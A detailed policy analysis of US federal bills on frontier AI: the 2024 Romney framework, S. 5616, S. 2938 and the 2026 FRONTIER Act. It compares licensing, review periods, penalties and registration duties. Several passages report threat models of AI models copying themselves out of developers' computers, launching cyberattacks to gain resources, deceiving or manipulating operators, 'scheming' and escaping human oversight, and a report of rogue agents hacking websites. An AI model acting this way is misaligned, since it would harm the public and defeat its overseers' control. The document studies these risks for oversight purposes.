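Seven months after Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework, four other senators proposed a narrower licence. On 16 April 2024, Mitt Romney of Utah, Jack Reed of Rhode Island, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Angus King of Maine sent a two-page framework with a letter to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group. They acknowledged that AI could spread disinformation, help fraudsters and affect jobs, but left those problems to other proposals (U.S. Senate, 2024). Their framework dealt only with the risk that AI would help someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. It would not have required any filing from companies selling facial recognition, which Blumenthal and Hawley would have licensed.

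The senators took much of their evidence from government officials. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory told a Senate committee in September 2023 that a small group working in secret with powerful AI tools could develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. The letter also cites a writer who got a chatbot to explain how to build a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material. The writer noted that the first answers contained little that wasn't already online, but further questions produced more precise ones. The senators conceded that a dedicated person could find much of this information without AI, but they were more worried about a single tool that collects it for people with no expertise.

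The framework covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or intended for fields such as bioengineering and cybersecurity. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jack Reed, described these models as "still yet to be developed". If so, no company would have needed a licence for any model it was selling in April 2024. This partly avoids Anderljung and colleagues' objection that licensing the models of 2023 might be disproportionate.

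### Chips, training and release

The framework would have placed duties on companies at three stages, the first before a model was built. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware for AI would have had to report large purchases or heavy use to an oversight body and check who their customers were, especially foreign ones. In September 2023, Microsoft's Brad Smith had suggested licensing cloud providers, but the senators asked only for reports and checks. The reports could have led officials to a developer that had failed to report itself, because training a frontier model takes a great many chips.

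At the second stage, a developer would notify the oversight body when it was developing a frontier model and again before starting a training run, but it wouldn't need permission to start. It would have to build in safeguards against the four risks and follow cybersecurity standards to keep anyone from stealing the model or leaking it early. The senators wrote only that developers "could be required" to report on their progress.

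At the third stage, before releasing a model, a developer would "undergo evaluation and obtain a license". The evaluation would consider only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four risks. Licences would be tiered by risk. Officials might let a developer publish the weights of a low-risk model for anyone to download, but limit a riskier one to vetted customers or to restricted public use. For example, they might allow only approved laboratories to use a model that is good at designing proteins.

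The Romney framework was clearer than the Blumenthal–Hawley framework about what the licence would permit. A company could train a model without a licence but would need one to release it. The tiers also reflected the fact that a developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. But the senators set no deadline for licensing decisions and didn't mention appeals or penalties.

They hadn't settled who would run the scheme either, and listed four possibilities:

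- a new body made up of several agencies, modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign takeovers of American companies for security risks
- the Department of Commerce, using its standards institute, NIST, and the bureau that handles export controls
- the Department of Energy, which oversees the national laboratories and has long experience with nuclear secrets
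- an entirely new agency

Nicholas Reese, a professor at New York University, objected to two of these options. In PYMNTS's *Proposed Federal AI Oversight Plan Faces Hurdles, Experts Say*, he said that Commerce and NIST "are not set up as 'oversight' agencies" and that Congress would have to change their powers by statute. He called a new agency "an extreme step" that would add a layer of approval for the military and the intelligence services. He preferred to give the work to an office in the Department of Homeland Security that already dealt with weapons of mass destruction. That office would still have had to hire people who could test AI models, and Congress would have had to give it licensing powers too.

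The senators asked for comments by 17 May. That month the working group they had written to issued its own report on AI policy, which "largely sidestepped" the threat to humanity, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). Romney told the outlet that the United States had still taken no regulatory action to restrict the kinds of conduct that could lead to such consequences. (The database entry AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) labels the framework as enacted, but it was only an attachment to a letter.)

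### The office in S. 5616

The four senators introduced their bill on 19 December 2024, with Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire as a fifth sponsor. They chose the Department of Commerce, which would have had 180 days to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, according to the text on Congress Docket. The president would have nominated an under secretary with national security experience to run the office, subject to Senate confirmation. The bill at least answered Reese's point about legal powers, since it would have created them.

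The bill kept part of the idea of a body drawn from several agencies. Eight agencies, including the National Security Agency and the National Nuclear Security Administration, would each have lent the office at least one employee for a year or more. The office would also have needed its own experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics.

Nobody at the May 2023 hearing had estimated what an AI licensing office would need, but S. 5616 included figures for staff and funding. The under secretary could hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on appointment, pay and dismissal, and so could pay engineers more than the standard government scale. The bill put no limit on ordinary staff. It authorised $50 million but didn't specify how many years the money had to cover. Fifty specialists on $300,000 each would have used it up in a little over three years, before the office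 paid anyone else or bought any computing. An authorisation doesn't provide money by itself, so Congress would still have had to appropriate the $50 million in a separate law.

Within a year of the bill becoming law, the under secretary would have had to design the evaluation for frontier models, issue standards for red-teaming and for checking customers, and write the regulations for the review process. The department could have spent half of that year opening the office. The evaluation would probably have been the hardest of these jobs to finish on time, given Amodei's doubts about existing tests.

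### The developer's test

The evaluation would have to measure how far a model increased the danger of a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat. The under secretary would first establish a baseline, which the bill defines as a person's ability to create such a threat without a covered frontier model. If a chemistry student could get halfway to a nerve agent with textbooks and a search engine, and three-quarters of the way with the new model, only the difference would count against the developer.

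The baseline accounts for the senators' concession that much dangerous information is already online. It excludes every covered frontier model, so a developer couldn't defend a model by pointing out that a rival's equally large model gives the same help. But it includes smaller models, so it would rise as they improved. A new frontier model could then pass more easily even though people could do more harm with it than with its predecessors.

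The developer would run the evaluation itself, on its own premises. The summary from the Office of Sen. Maggie Hassan aptly called this a "take-home test". The developer would then send the under secretary the results and a written notice that it was seeking to deploy the model. Officials would score the results against standard rubrics to decide whether the model had sufficient safeguards.

Officials could ask for any additional materials they needed. Read broadly, that power might have included access to the model, but the bill did not expressly let the office run its own tests. A developer that tested its model badly could therefore have submitted reassuring results that officials had no sure way to check.

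### The 90-day review

After receiving the notice, the under secretary "may initiate a review" but doesn't have to. In a review, officials would assess the results, decide whether the developer had done enough to prevent dangerous outputs, and check that it was following the rest of the law. They would have 90 days to finish, and would have to tell the developer the outcome within five days of finishing.

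The under secretary could then prohibit deployment if the review found that the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security from the listed threats. The developer would be entitled to an explanation, and could submit new material and request a second review, which the under secretary would have to prioritize and complete within another 90 days. The developer could also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, the under secretary's superior, who would have 90 days to confirm or change the decision. The bill doesn't mention a further appeal to a court.

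If the office accepted a developer's notice on 15 March, the first review would end by mid-June. If the under secretary banned the model and the developer immediately asked for a second review, that review could last until mid-September, and an appeal after that could last until shortly before Christmas.

The 90 days run from the date the under secretary accepts the notice, not the date the developer sends it, and the bill sets no deadline for acceptance. CFIUS, which reviews foreign takeovers, says its review period also begins only after its staff decide that a notice is complete. But the U.S. Code generally gives CFIUS ten business days to accept a notice or comment on it, provided the parties agree that the deal falls under its authority. Without such a limit, the AI office could have asked for repeated corrections before the 90 days began.

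### "A presumption of approval"

Hassan's office announced that the bill would "ensure a presumption of approval to prevent unnecessary roadblocks to deployment". The bill contains neither those words nor any instruction to treat a model as safe until officials show otherwise. In a review, the under secretary would determine whether the developer had sufficiently reduced the risks.

The procedure did favour release in other ways. A developer could go ahead if officials did nothing, whereas the April framework required their approval. The office could also decide not to review a model at all, and a ban required a finding against that particular model.

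So the summary is roughly right about what would happen if nobody acted, but it overstates how hard a ban would be to impose. A true presumption would help a developer whose test results were ambiguous, because officials would have to resolve the doubt in its favour, whereas under the bill as written they could resolve it either way. The sponsors also didn't specify what would happen if a review took longer than 90 days, though a developer could have argued in court that a late ban was invalid.

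### Could a company release its model during the review?

Nothing in the bill clearly forbids a developer from releasing its model the day after sending in the notice. Anyone "seeking to deploy" a covered model must run the evaluation and send notice with the results, but the bill doesn't require any wait between the notice and the release. The enforcement section bars people from deploying a model only once the under secretary has prohibited it.

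Congress has written much clearer waiting periods for company mergers. The U.S. Code's *Premerger notification and waiting period* section bars companies above certain sizes from completing a merger until they have notified the government and the waiting period has expired. The sponsors described their scheme as "similar to CFIUS", which can instead suspend a deal that may threaten national security for as long as the review lasts. S. 5616 sets its time limit in nearly the same words as the CFIUS rules, and its 90 days equal the committee's 45-day review plus its 45-day investigation. But the bill contains no power to suspend a release.

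The bill didn't create a waiting period on its own. A judge might have inferred one, because the bill calls the process a "pre-deployment review", and a review of up to 90 days makes little sense if the model may already be on sale. But that would be a lot to infer from a law that allows fines of up to $1 million a day, since courts are wary of punishing people for breaking a rule that Congress didn't write down. A more promising basis for a waiting period is a short clause that allows, but doesn't require, the Secretary of Commerce to set timelines for the duties to file. The Secretary could have required notice at least 95 days before release, for instance, which would usually have given officials time to finish the review.

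This would have mattered more for models with published weights, because a later ban would have come too late to withdraw them. A company that offered a model through its own servers could have obeyed the ban by shutting off access.

### Penalties, and companies that never file

Under the bill, anyone who knowingly deployed a model after the under secretary had prohibited it could have gone to prison for up to ten years. For breaking any other requirement, or a regulation issued under the bill, the under secretary would have imposed a fine of up to $1 million a day. The fine didn't depend on what the offender knew, and it also applied to data-centre owners and chip sellers, so a company could have faced a large fine for a clerical error. The under secretary could presumably have kept such fines small, because the bill set a maximum and no minimum. The Attorney General could also have asked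 a federal court to enforce the law.

The prison sentence wouldn't have applied to a company that never filed, because it covered only the release of a prohibited model. The under secretary could prohibit a model only after a review, and could open a review only after receiving a notice. A developer that released a model without filing would have faced the daily fine and perhaps a court order, while executives of a company that filed, received a ban and released anyway could have gone to prison.

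CFIUS, by contrast, can begin a review on its own initiative, and the law requires it to have a process for finding deals that nobody reported. It can also reopen a finished review if a company gave it false information. The bill gave the AI office no express power to start or reopen reviews in these ways. If researchers found a serious danger in a model six months after its release, the under secretary would have had no clear way to act unless the developer filed a new notice.

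### From the framework to the bill

The table sets the two texts side by side.

| Subject | Framework, April 2024 | S. 5616, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | The same four, plus radiological |
| Chip sellers and cloud providers | Report large purchases or use; vet customers | Check foreign customers; report on doing so |
| Data-centre owners | No separate duty | Report each large facility's owner and location |
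| Starting to develop a model | Notify | No notice |
| Before a training run | Notify | No notice |
| During development | Build in safeguards; meet security standards; possibly report | Meet red-teaming and security standards; report on both |
| Before release | Undergo evaluation and obtain a licence | Run the evaluation; send notice and results |
| Official decision | License, in tiers | Prohibit, or take no action |
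| Time limit | None given | 90 days from acceptance of the notice |
| Publishing the weights | Possible for low-risk models | Same procedure as any other release |
| Overseer | Four options | New office in Commerce |
| Penalties | None given | Fines of up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison |

The bill drops the word "licence" and no longer requires a positive decision before a model is released. The sponsors didn't explain why in their announcement. Moran said they had received feedback from the technology industry, government and others, but he didn't connect it to any particular change. A power to prohibit release is easier to defend to companies worried about delay, because the government has to justify stopping a release. It is also riskier if the office has too few staff to review every model.

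The bill also dropped the framework's licence tiers. It counts any access outside the developer's custody as deployment, including access for a few trusted customers. If a model was suitable for approved hospitals but not for the general public, the under secretary would have had to ban it everywhere or allow it everywhere. The developer might have informally promised a limited launch in return for the AI office not banning the model, but the office, unlike CFIUS, had no power to write such conditions into a binding agreement and enforce them.

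The loss of notice before training meant that officials might first hear about a model when it was nearly ready to sell. They could have learned something earlier from the reports developers had to make on how they were following the standards for red-teaming and cybersecurity. The bill's definition of a developer includes a company taking steps to begin a training run, so the Secretary could have used the power to set timelines to make the first report due before training began. But that report would have covered the company's precautions, and the bill didn't require the company to announce the run itself.

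The bill kept the framework's rules on hardware but weakened them in one respect. Sellers would have reported mainly on their own compliance and flagged customers or transactions that might threaten national security, rather than reporting large purchases and heavy use as the framework proposed. The nearest thing to a register in the bill was a requirement that owners of the largest data centres give the office a name and a location. Officials would have learned where a company could train a frontier model, but not who was training one there.

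The bill would have required customer checks only for foreign persons, and it counted any company organised under American law as a United States person. A foreign group could therefore have set up a firm in Delaware and bought chips through it. Sellers would have had to collect information on who ultimately owned a foreign customer, but they would have had no clear duty to ask the Delaware firm who owned it.

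### Misuse and loss of control

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI more capable than people, wrote one of the more detailed responses to the April framework. It called the framework "an excellent first step" but objected that the senators had considered only misuse, in which a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm. MIRI was also worried that a model could cause harm by its own behaviour, even when the people using it are careful and mean well.

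MIRI's examples of what to look for included a model launching a cyberattack to obtain more resources, copying itself out of the developer's computers, or manipulating the people who operate it. MIRI also cited a minor case that had already happened. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, which Microsoft had neither intended nor expected.

If the danger comes from the model itself, a check just before release may be too late, because the model could cause trouble during training or while the developer's staff are using it. MIRI therefore wanted developers to test for such behaviour from the training stage onwards, and wanted security standards that would prevent a model's escape as well as its theft.

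S. 5616 went in the opposite direction and would have forbidden the under secretary to require the evaluation for any risks beyond the chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber ones. Tests of hacking skills would have been allowed, and these have some bearing on loss of control, because a model that can break into computers for a criminal might also be able to do so unprompted. But officials couldn't have required developers to test whether a model tended to disobey instructions or deceive its operators as part of the evaluation. The duty to file also wouldn't have applied to models that developers kept for their own use. The office would have had to send Congress a study of "unforeseen challenges and new risks" every two years, which could have covered loss of control but wouldn't have obliged companies to do anything.

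The sponsors had some reason to keep the test narrow. MIRI itself said that measuring a model's autonomy was much harder than measuring the help it could give a person, and that researchers would probably need significant advances first. Developers could reasonably object to a compulsory test that nobody knew how to write. That would justify leaving loss of control out of the first version, but it is a weaker reason for forbidding officials to add it later. If researchers had worked out a good test in 2026, the office would have had to wait for Congress to amend the law.

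MIRI's other requests had little more success. It said AI laboratories shouldn't be "grading their own homework" and asked for compulsory outside audits, but the bill still let laboratories do their own testing. MIRI also wanted a regulator that could lower the compute threshold quickly as training became more efficient, but the bill only allowed the Secretary to recommend that Congress make changes.

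MIRI also warned that anyone with a model's weights can quickly and cheaply undo the training that teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. It concluded that officials should judge an open model as though it had never had that training. The bill didn't require this but would have allowed it, because the under secretary would have had to write the rubrics for deciding which safeguards were sufficient. Many open models would have passed a rubric that gave full credit for refusals but failed a stricter one.

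### Supporters of the bill

The day after the bill was introduced, the Center for AI Policy welcomed it as the first federal bill to provide for robust oversight of frontier AI. The group backed the bill even though it lacked the licence that the group had supported a year earlier in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. In the group's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), executive director Jason Green-Lowe said the bill would buy "a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation". He praised it for combining business-friendly features, such as the presumption of approval and the 90-day deadline, with possible jail time and large fines.

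The statement was more confident than the text justified. The presumption came from the sponsors' summary, and the statement assumed that all 50 special hires would review models, although some might have done other work. It also described the fines as penalties for "known violations", when only the prison sentence required knowledge. The bill could deliver much of that security only if the office chose to review the riskiest models and finished before their release.

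The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also supported the bill. Writing on its behalf in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, MacKenzie said the bill guarded against "the misuse and misalignment" of powerful models. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, which is close to what MIRI had asked the senators to cover. The bill's limits on testing make it hard to defend the claim that it guards against misalignment.

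The bill made the test and the notice compulsory for developers. It also allowed NIST to offer companies technical help and advice on reducing the risks, but did not require it to. This optional help gave some basis for the description in FedScoop, a news site about technology in the federal government, of the new office as a way of "assisting frontier AI model developers".

Neither group expected the bill to pass that month. Green-Lowe said it came too late for that Congress and called it a blueprint for 2025. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would serve as "a bipartisan launchpad for action next Congress". Romney retired from the Senate two weeks later, so any new version would need a different lead sponsor.

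## The 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill and compulsory federal testing

On 29 September 2025, nine months after the Romney group introduced S. 5616, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938. It would create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Department of Energy to test frontier models, and would require developers to take part. In 2023 the two senators had wanted to require licences from the start, but this bill would have officials study the models first and then advise Congress on whether and how to regulate them.

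### What a developer would have to do

Under the U.S. Senate text, the Secretary of Energy would have 90 days after enactment to open the programme. A company with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations would have to "participate in the program" and hand over, on request, whatever the Secretary needed to run it, possibly including the model weights. The company could not deploy the model without doing both. Deployment has the same broad meaning as in S. 5616.

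The programme would offer standardised, classified testing. Its red teams would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated attackers, and would try to trick models into ignoring their safeguards. Outside assessors would also examine models where feasible. The company would then receive a formal report on the risks and safety measures the testers identified.

The testers would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". These include use of a model as a weapon by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, threats to critical infrastructure, loss of control, and "scheming", in which an AI system deceives its operators. MIRI's complaint that the Romney framework ignored loss of control therefore doesn't apply to this bill.

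The definitions are loose, though. Loss of control covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which could describe a chatbot that writes 80 words when asked for 50. The list of incidents also includes a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. A red team can find out whether a model will write malicious software, but not how many people will lose their jobs because of the model. Loose definitions do limited harm while officials are only gathering data, but they would cause much more trouble if a company's permission to sell a model depended on them.

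### Could the department refuse a model?

The bill sets no pass mark and doesn't give the Secretary the power to reject a model. A developer may deploy a model whatever the tests find, as long as it is taking part in the testing program and has answered the department's requests. It could release a model even after a report that the model gives useful help with nerve agents, whereas S. 5616 would have let officials ban that model. The department would also develop recommended ways to contain or reduce the risks, but the developer wouldn't have to adopt them.

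Some press coverage overstated the bill's requirements. Nextgov reported that developers couldn't deploy a model until it met the bill's "required safety criteria", and Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) said developers would submit information for "testing and approval". The bill contains no such criteria and no approval step. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* said systems would be sidelined until developers showed that their products complied, but the bill requires compliance from the developer and sets no standard for the product. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) was closer to the text, reporting that developers could not deploy until they complied with the programme's requirements.

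The bill does not define "participate", so it is unclear how long a developer might have to wait before releasing a model. Participating could mean only enrolling and cooperating, or it could also mean letting the department finish its tests before release. The second reading would be hard on companies because the bill sets no deadline for the tests. The programme's duty to "offer" testing favours the first reading, since people can usually decline an offer, but that is hard to reconcile with compulsory participation.

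The bill sets no later start date for its duties, so they would apply as soon as it became law, up to 90 days before there was a programme to join. Read literally, the bill would prohibit every deployment of a frontier model in that period. A court would probably look for a way around this result, but the drafters could have avoided it by adding a sentence that delayed the ban until the programme opened.

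### At least $1 million a day

Under S. 2938, a developer that broke any of these rules would face a fine of "not less than $1,000,000 per day", with no upper limit. In S. 5616, $1 million a day had been the maximum. A violation lasting a year would therefore cost at least $365 million under S. 2938. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* judged the figure high enough to stop companies from treating fines as a cost of doing business. That is certainly true of a start-up, but less certain for the largest developers, which spend billions of dollars on their models.

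Because the minimum fine is fixed, even small violations would carry large penalties. A company that sent one document three days late would owe at least $3 million. The same minimum would apply to a much smaller firm that had substantially modified someone else's frontier model, because the bill counts that firm as a developer too. The fine doesn't depend on what the offender knew. The bill doesn't specify who would impose the fine or how a company could contest it, and it contains no prison sentence.

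### The plan for permanent oversight

The Secretary would have 360 days from the bill's becoming law to send Congress a detailed recommendation for federal oversight. In the example above, the plan would have been due on 27 December 2026, after at most about nine months of testing unless the department opened the programme early. The plan would have to:

- analyse the test results, including any signs that models could copy themselves, deceive their operators or automate AI development
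- recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and oversight structures based on those results
- outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically and continuously
- propose rules that could keep up as developers got more capability from the same computing
- suggest any new office, agency or funding that permanent oversight would need
- assess whether the tested systems might escape human oversight or threaten humanity, and set out options for dealing with imminent dangers

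The Secretary would update the plan at least once a year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, which in the example means 1 January 2033. The plan "shall" recommend licensing requirements, so the Secretary would have to do more than consider them. A Secretary who disliked licensing could presumably recommend very light requirements, and Congress could ignore any recommendation.

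The programme would also have to propose options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work independently for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that escape human control. The bill does not authorize the department to nationalize AI, and Congress would have to pass another law before the government could take over a company. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* incorrectly says that the department "would be allowed to nationalize the technology".

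### What happened to the register and the independent body

S. 2938 replaces the 2023 framework's independent oversight body with the Department of Energy, whose head the president can dismiss. Biometric Update noted the department's practical appeal, since it has long experience in national security research and runs some of the world's most capable supercomputers. The publication also expected civil-liberties groups and industry to question the choice of an energy agency over a new commission. The bill omits the framework's conflict-of-interest rules and provides for independence mainly through outside assessments, which the department would arrange only "to the extent feasible".

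The bill replaces registration with testing. It has no registration form, enrolment deadline, list of companies or models, or duty to keep information current. The department could compile a list of participants for its own use, and the Secretary might treat enrolment as part of participation, but the bill doesn't expressly require a company to disclose that it has trained a frontier model.

This omission weakens the duty to hand over materials, because officials can't request materials for a model they don't know about. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) otherwise praises the bill but criticizes it for not requiring disclosure before training or before a company uses a model internally. The bill goes slightly further than this criticism suggests, because the Secretary's power to request materials doesn't depend on a planned release. It could therefore reach a finished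 model that a company intends to sell but so far uses only in-house. However, someone would first have to tell the department about the model, which a simple register of models or a notice before each training run would have done.

The bill also drops the framework's incident reporting and its public database of models and incidents. Biometric Update quoted Daniel Ho of Stanford University, who has cautioned that testing before release is important "but it is not enough"; he also wants failures reported after release. The Secretary's yearly updates to Congress would be a poor substitute, because companies would have no duty to report failures. In the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Blumenthal said the bill would give the public the information it needed to benefit from AI, but the bill requires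 no public report. The test reports would go to the companies and the plan to Congress.

### Regulation without a power of approval

Coyle (2025), in *Review*, a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, conceded that the bill gives the Energy Department no power to regulate developers, but argued that requiring information under threat of a penalty makes the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" that is certain to grow into active regulation. Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, went further, calling the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", according to Reason.

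The bill's text supports much of Coyle's first claim. A company that refused to cooperate would lose the right to release its model, a heavier consequence than most reporting laws impose. The department could ask for more material as often as it liked, so long as the material was "necessary to carry out the program", and the company couldn't deploy its model until it answered. If a test result alarmed officials, they could therefore delay a release by sending one request after another. The company could ask a court to decide whether a request was necessary, but few companies would want to do so while fines of at least $1 million a day built up.

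The ban on deployment applies to any person who isn't meeting the duties, so a developer that withheld the training data for an old model might also be unable to release a new one.

Ball's term "veto" overstates this power. Officials could delay an uncooperative company, but they would have no legal ground to stop a cooperative one from releasing a dangerous model. A developer with complete records and good lawyers could keep releasing models that had done badly in every test. It might still hesitate after a bad government report, which could drive away customers, raise its insurance costs or be used against it in court. That pressure would come from outside the bill, and it would be weaker if the report stayed classified.

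Coyle's prediction that the scheme would grow is harder to support from the text. Coyle pointed out that the bill doesn't prohibit the department from regulating, but the lack of a prohibition isn't enough, because a federal agency needs a grant of power from Congress. The senators kept the important decisions for Congress. Even a new definition of the systems covered would take effect only after a joint resolution approving it became law. The programme could still make regulation more likely, as the sponsors plainly intended, by giving Congress trained staff, test results and a finished plan.

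### Reasons for and against

Hawley said the risks of AI were growing "unchecked and underreported", and Blumenthal accused companies of rushing unsafe products to market without basic testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had backed S. 5616, supported this bill too. According to MacKenzie, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, the group's president, Brad Carson, argued that Congress needs to take oversight seriously if AI developers are right that their systems could surpass human intelligence. The MIRI post cited as benefits the information the government would gain and the precedent of imposing even small costs on AI development when necessary. It also cited the mention of nationalisation as evidence that the sponsors were serious about superintelligence.

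A year later, in September 2026, the sponsors wrote to congressional leaders that swarms of rogue AI agents had hacked public websites and systems, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", as Solender reported. Hawley also made a more modest case in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), saying that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it" so that it would continue.

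By then some of the bill's supporters were asking for more than it offered. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups called for compulsory independent evaluation and binding government safety standards. They wanted models examined before companies' internal use as well as before release. S. 2938 would provide much of that evaluation but no binding standards.

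Opponents objected first to the cost. Reason argued that developers would spend time and money making their tools excessively safe instead of maintaining America's lead in AI. It also argued that Hawley's fears about jobs were overblown.

The most detailed objections were to a later proposal that copied the programme. In March 2026, the month she cosponsored S. 2938, Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. According to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, Title VI creates the same Energy Department programme, with the same duty to take part and the same bar on deployment. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) argued that this would duplicate the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the office within NIST that already tests models by agreement with developers. The paper said CAISI's creation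 had settled the question in favour of voluntary testing rather than an "FDA for AI models", after the agency that approves medicines.

Congress, however, hadn't settled anything. The think tank itself wanted lawmakers to establish CAISI in statute. Voluntary testing also lasts only as long as companies agree to it, and Hawley wanted to fix that weakness.

The think tank's warning about theft is more persuasive. A model's weights can fit on a thumb drive, and foreign governments want them. The Energy Department suffered 159 successful cyber intrusions between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence got into its business networks in 2020, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a plant that makes parts for nuclear weapons. S. 2938 provides for classified testing but sets no rules for storing weights. The bill allows the department to demand weights but does not require it to, so the Secretary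 could reduce the danger by testing models on the developers' own computers.

Both Coyle and the think tank noted that the programme came with no new money. The Energy Department would have to assemble expert red teams and start classified testing within 90 days, using existing funds and staff. S. 5616 had authorised some new money for a smaller task.

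## The 2026 FRONTIER Act and annual registration of developers

Unlike S. 2938, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would create a register of developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with four cosponsors. Its registration clause, section 4(k) in the text posted by Trahan's office, sets a deadline, fee and penalty, which Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework did not include.

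### What section 4(k) requires

A "large frontier developer" may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. The term covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and meet revenue and spending tests, including at least $1 billion spent on AI over three years. The statement lists the company's name, offices, main owners and three contacts. The company files it with a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

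The duty would begin a year after the bill became law, or 90 days after a company first qualified as large, whichever came later. If the president signed the bill on 15 December 2026, existing large developers would have to file a statement by 15 December 2027. A company that first qualified as large on 1 June 2029 would have until 30 August.

Companies would renew the statement every year. If they transferred ownership of a frontier model or the information in the statement materially changed, they would have to renew it by the date of the change. A private company would have to list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more, so a start-up taking money from a large new investor would probably have to refile by the day the deal closed. The fees would cover the cost of running the register, and the Under Secretary would publish a list of the companies that had filed.

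A company that works on a frontier model without a current statement, files false information or pays the fee late would owe a fixed $10,000 a day, regardless of what it knew. But the bill penalises false statements in the reports developers publish on their models only if they are made knowingly, and it excuses reasonable mistakes made in good faith.

A developer that went a full year without registering would owe $3.65 million in penalties, about 1 per cent of what the smallest covered company spends on AI in an average year. The minimum penalty for a year-long violation under S. 2938 is a hundred times higher.

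Section 4(j) could matter more to an unregistered company. It sets a penalty of up to $1 million a day for violating "this section" and lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction. The registration clause is part of section 4, so section 4(j) appears to apply to it also. A court might well decide that the specific $10,000 fine displaces the general one, but that argument is weaker against the injunction, because section 4(k) doesn't provide for a court order. A judge could therefore order a company to stop training until it registered, which would cost a large developer far more than the $10,000 fine. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* mentions the $1 million penalty but not the $10,000 one.

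### Does "may not develop" create a licence?

Section 4(k) begins like a licensing law. It prohibits development until the company has taken a required step, and it covers training and internal use as well as release. On paper, this ban is broader than those in S. 5616 and S. 2938, which restricted only deployment.

But a licence also needs an authority that can refuse or revoke it. Under section 4(k), a company meets its duty by filing and paying. The bill gives the Under Secretary no grounds for rejecting a truthful, complete statement and no power to suspend one. A company whose models had failed every safety test could renew on time and stay on the list. Its registration would be like a drone owner's, whereas the Securities and Exchange Commission can revoke the registration of companies it oversees.

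The Under Secretary could still create some difficulty over paperwork, because the official would prescribe the form of the statement and might treat a filing in the wrong form as no filing at all. The bill gives no deadline for issuing the form or setting the fee, so if the office were late, companies could be barred from development with no way to register. A court would be unlikely, though, to fine anyone for failing to submit a form that had not been issued. The bill lists what the statement must contain, so officials couldn't turn registration into licensing by adding a safety test to the form.

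Congress might add the test later, as opponents of licensing could point out. But a Congress with the votes for a licensing law wouldn't need section 4(k), because the existing ban would save its drafters only one sentence.

### Companies on the list, and what it leaves out

The register would list companies, not their models. A developer with ten frontier models would file one statement, which wouldn't have to name any of them. This makes one renewal rule rather odd, because a company that sells a model would have to refile even though the new statement wouldn't have to mention the sale.

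The register wouldn't give officials advance warning of training runs either. A company becomes a frontier developer only once it has begun training a frontier model, and after it qualifies as large it has at least 90 days to file. A newcomer could therefore be well into its first run before it appeared on the register. Registered companies wouldn't have to announce new runs.

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues argued for registration because governments didn't know who was training advanced models. That argument offers less support for this register, because a company that has spent $1 billion on AI is easy to notice. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, said the bill focused on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight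 of Advanced AI* (2026). Officials are more likely to overlook a small company that has found a cheap way to train a very large model, and that company wouldn't have to register.

For the well-known companies, registration would give the government an up-to-date record of owners and the name of someone responsible for answering its questions. That could help if someone stole a model's weights overnight, but it is a modest benefit from a clause that makes unregistered development illegal.

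### Reports and audits

Officials would learn about models through the bill's other duties. Any frontier developer, large or small, would have to publish a report on its own website about each new or substantially modified frontier model, no later than the model's release. It would send the Under Secretary a copy only in certain cases, such as when it had redacted something. The public list would help officials and researchers know whose websites to check, but it would omit the smaller developers who also had to publish.

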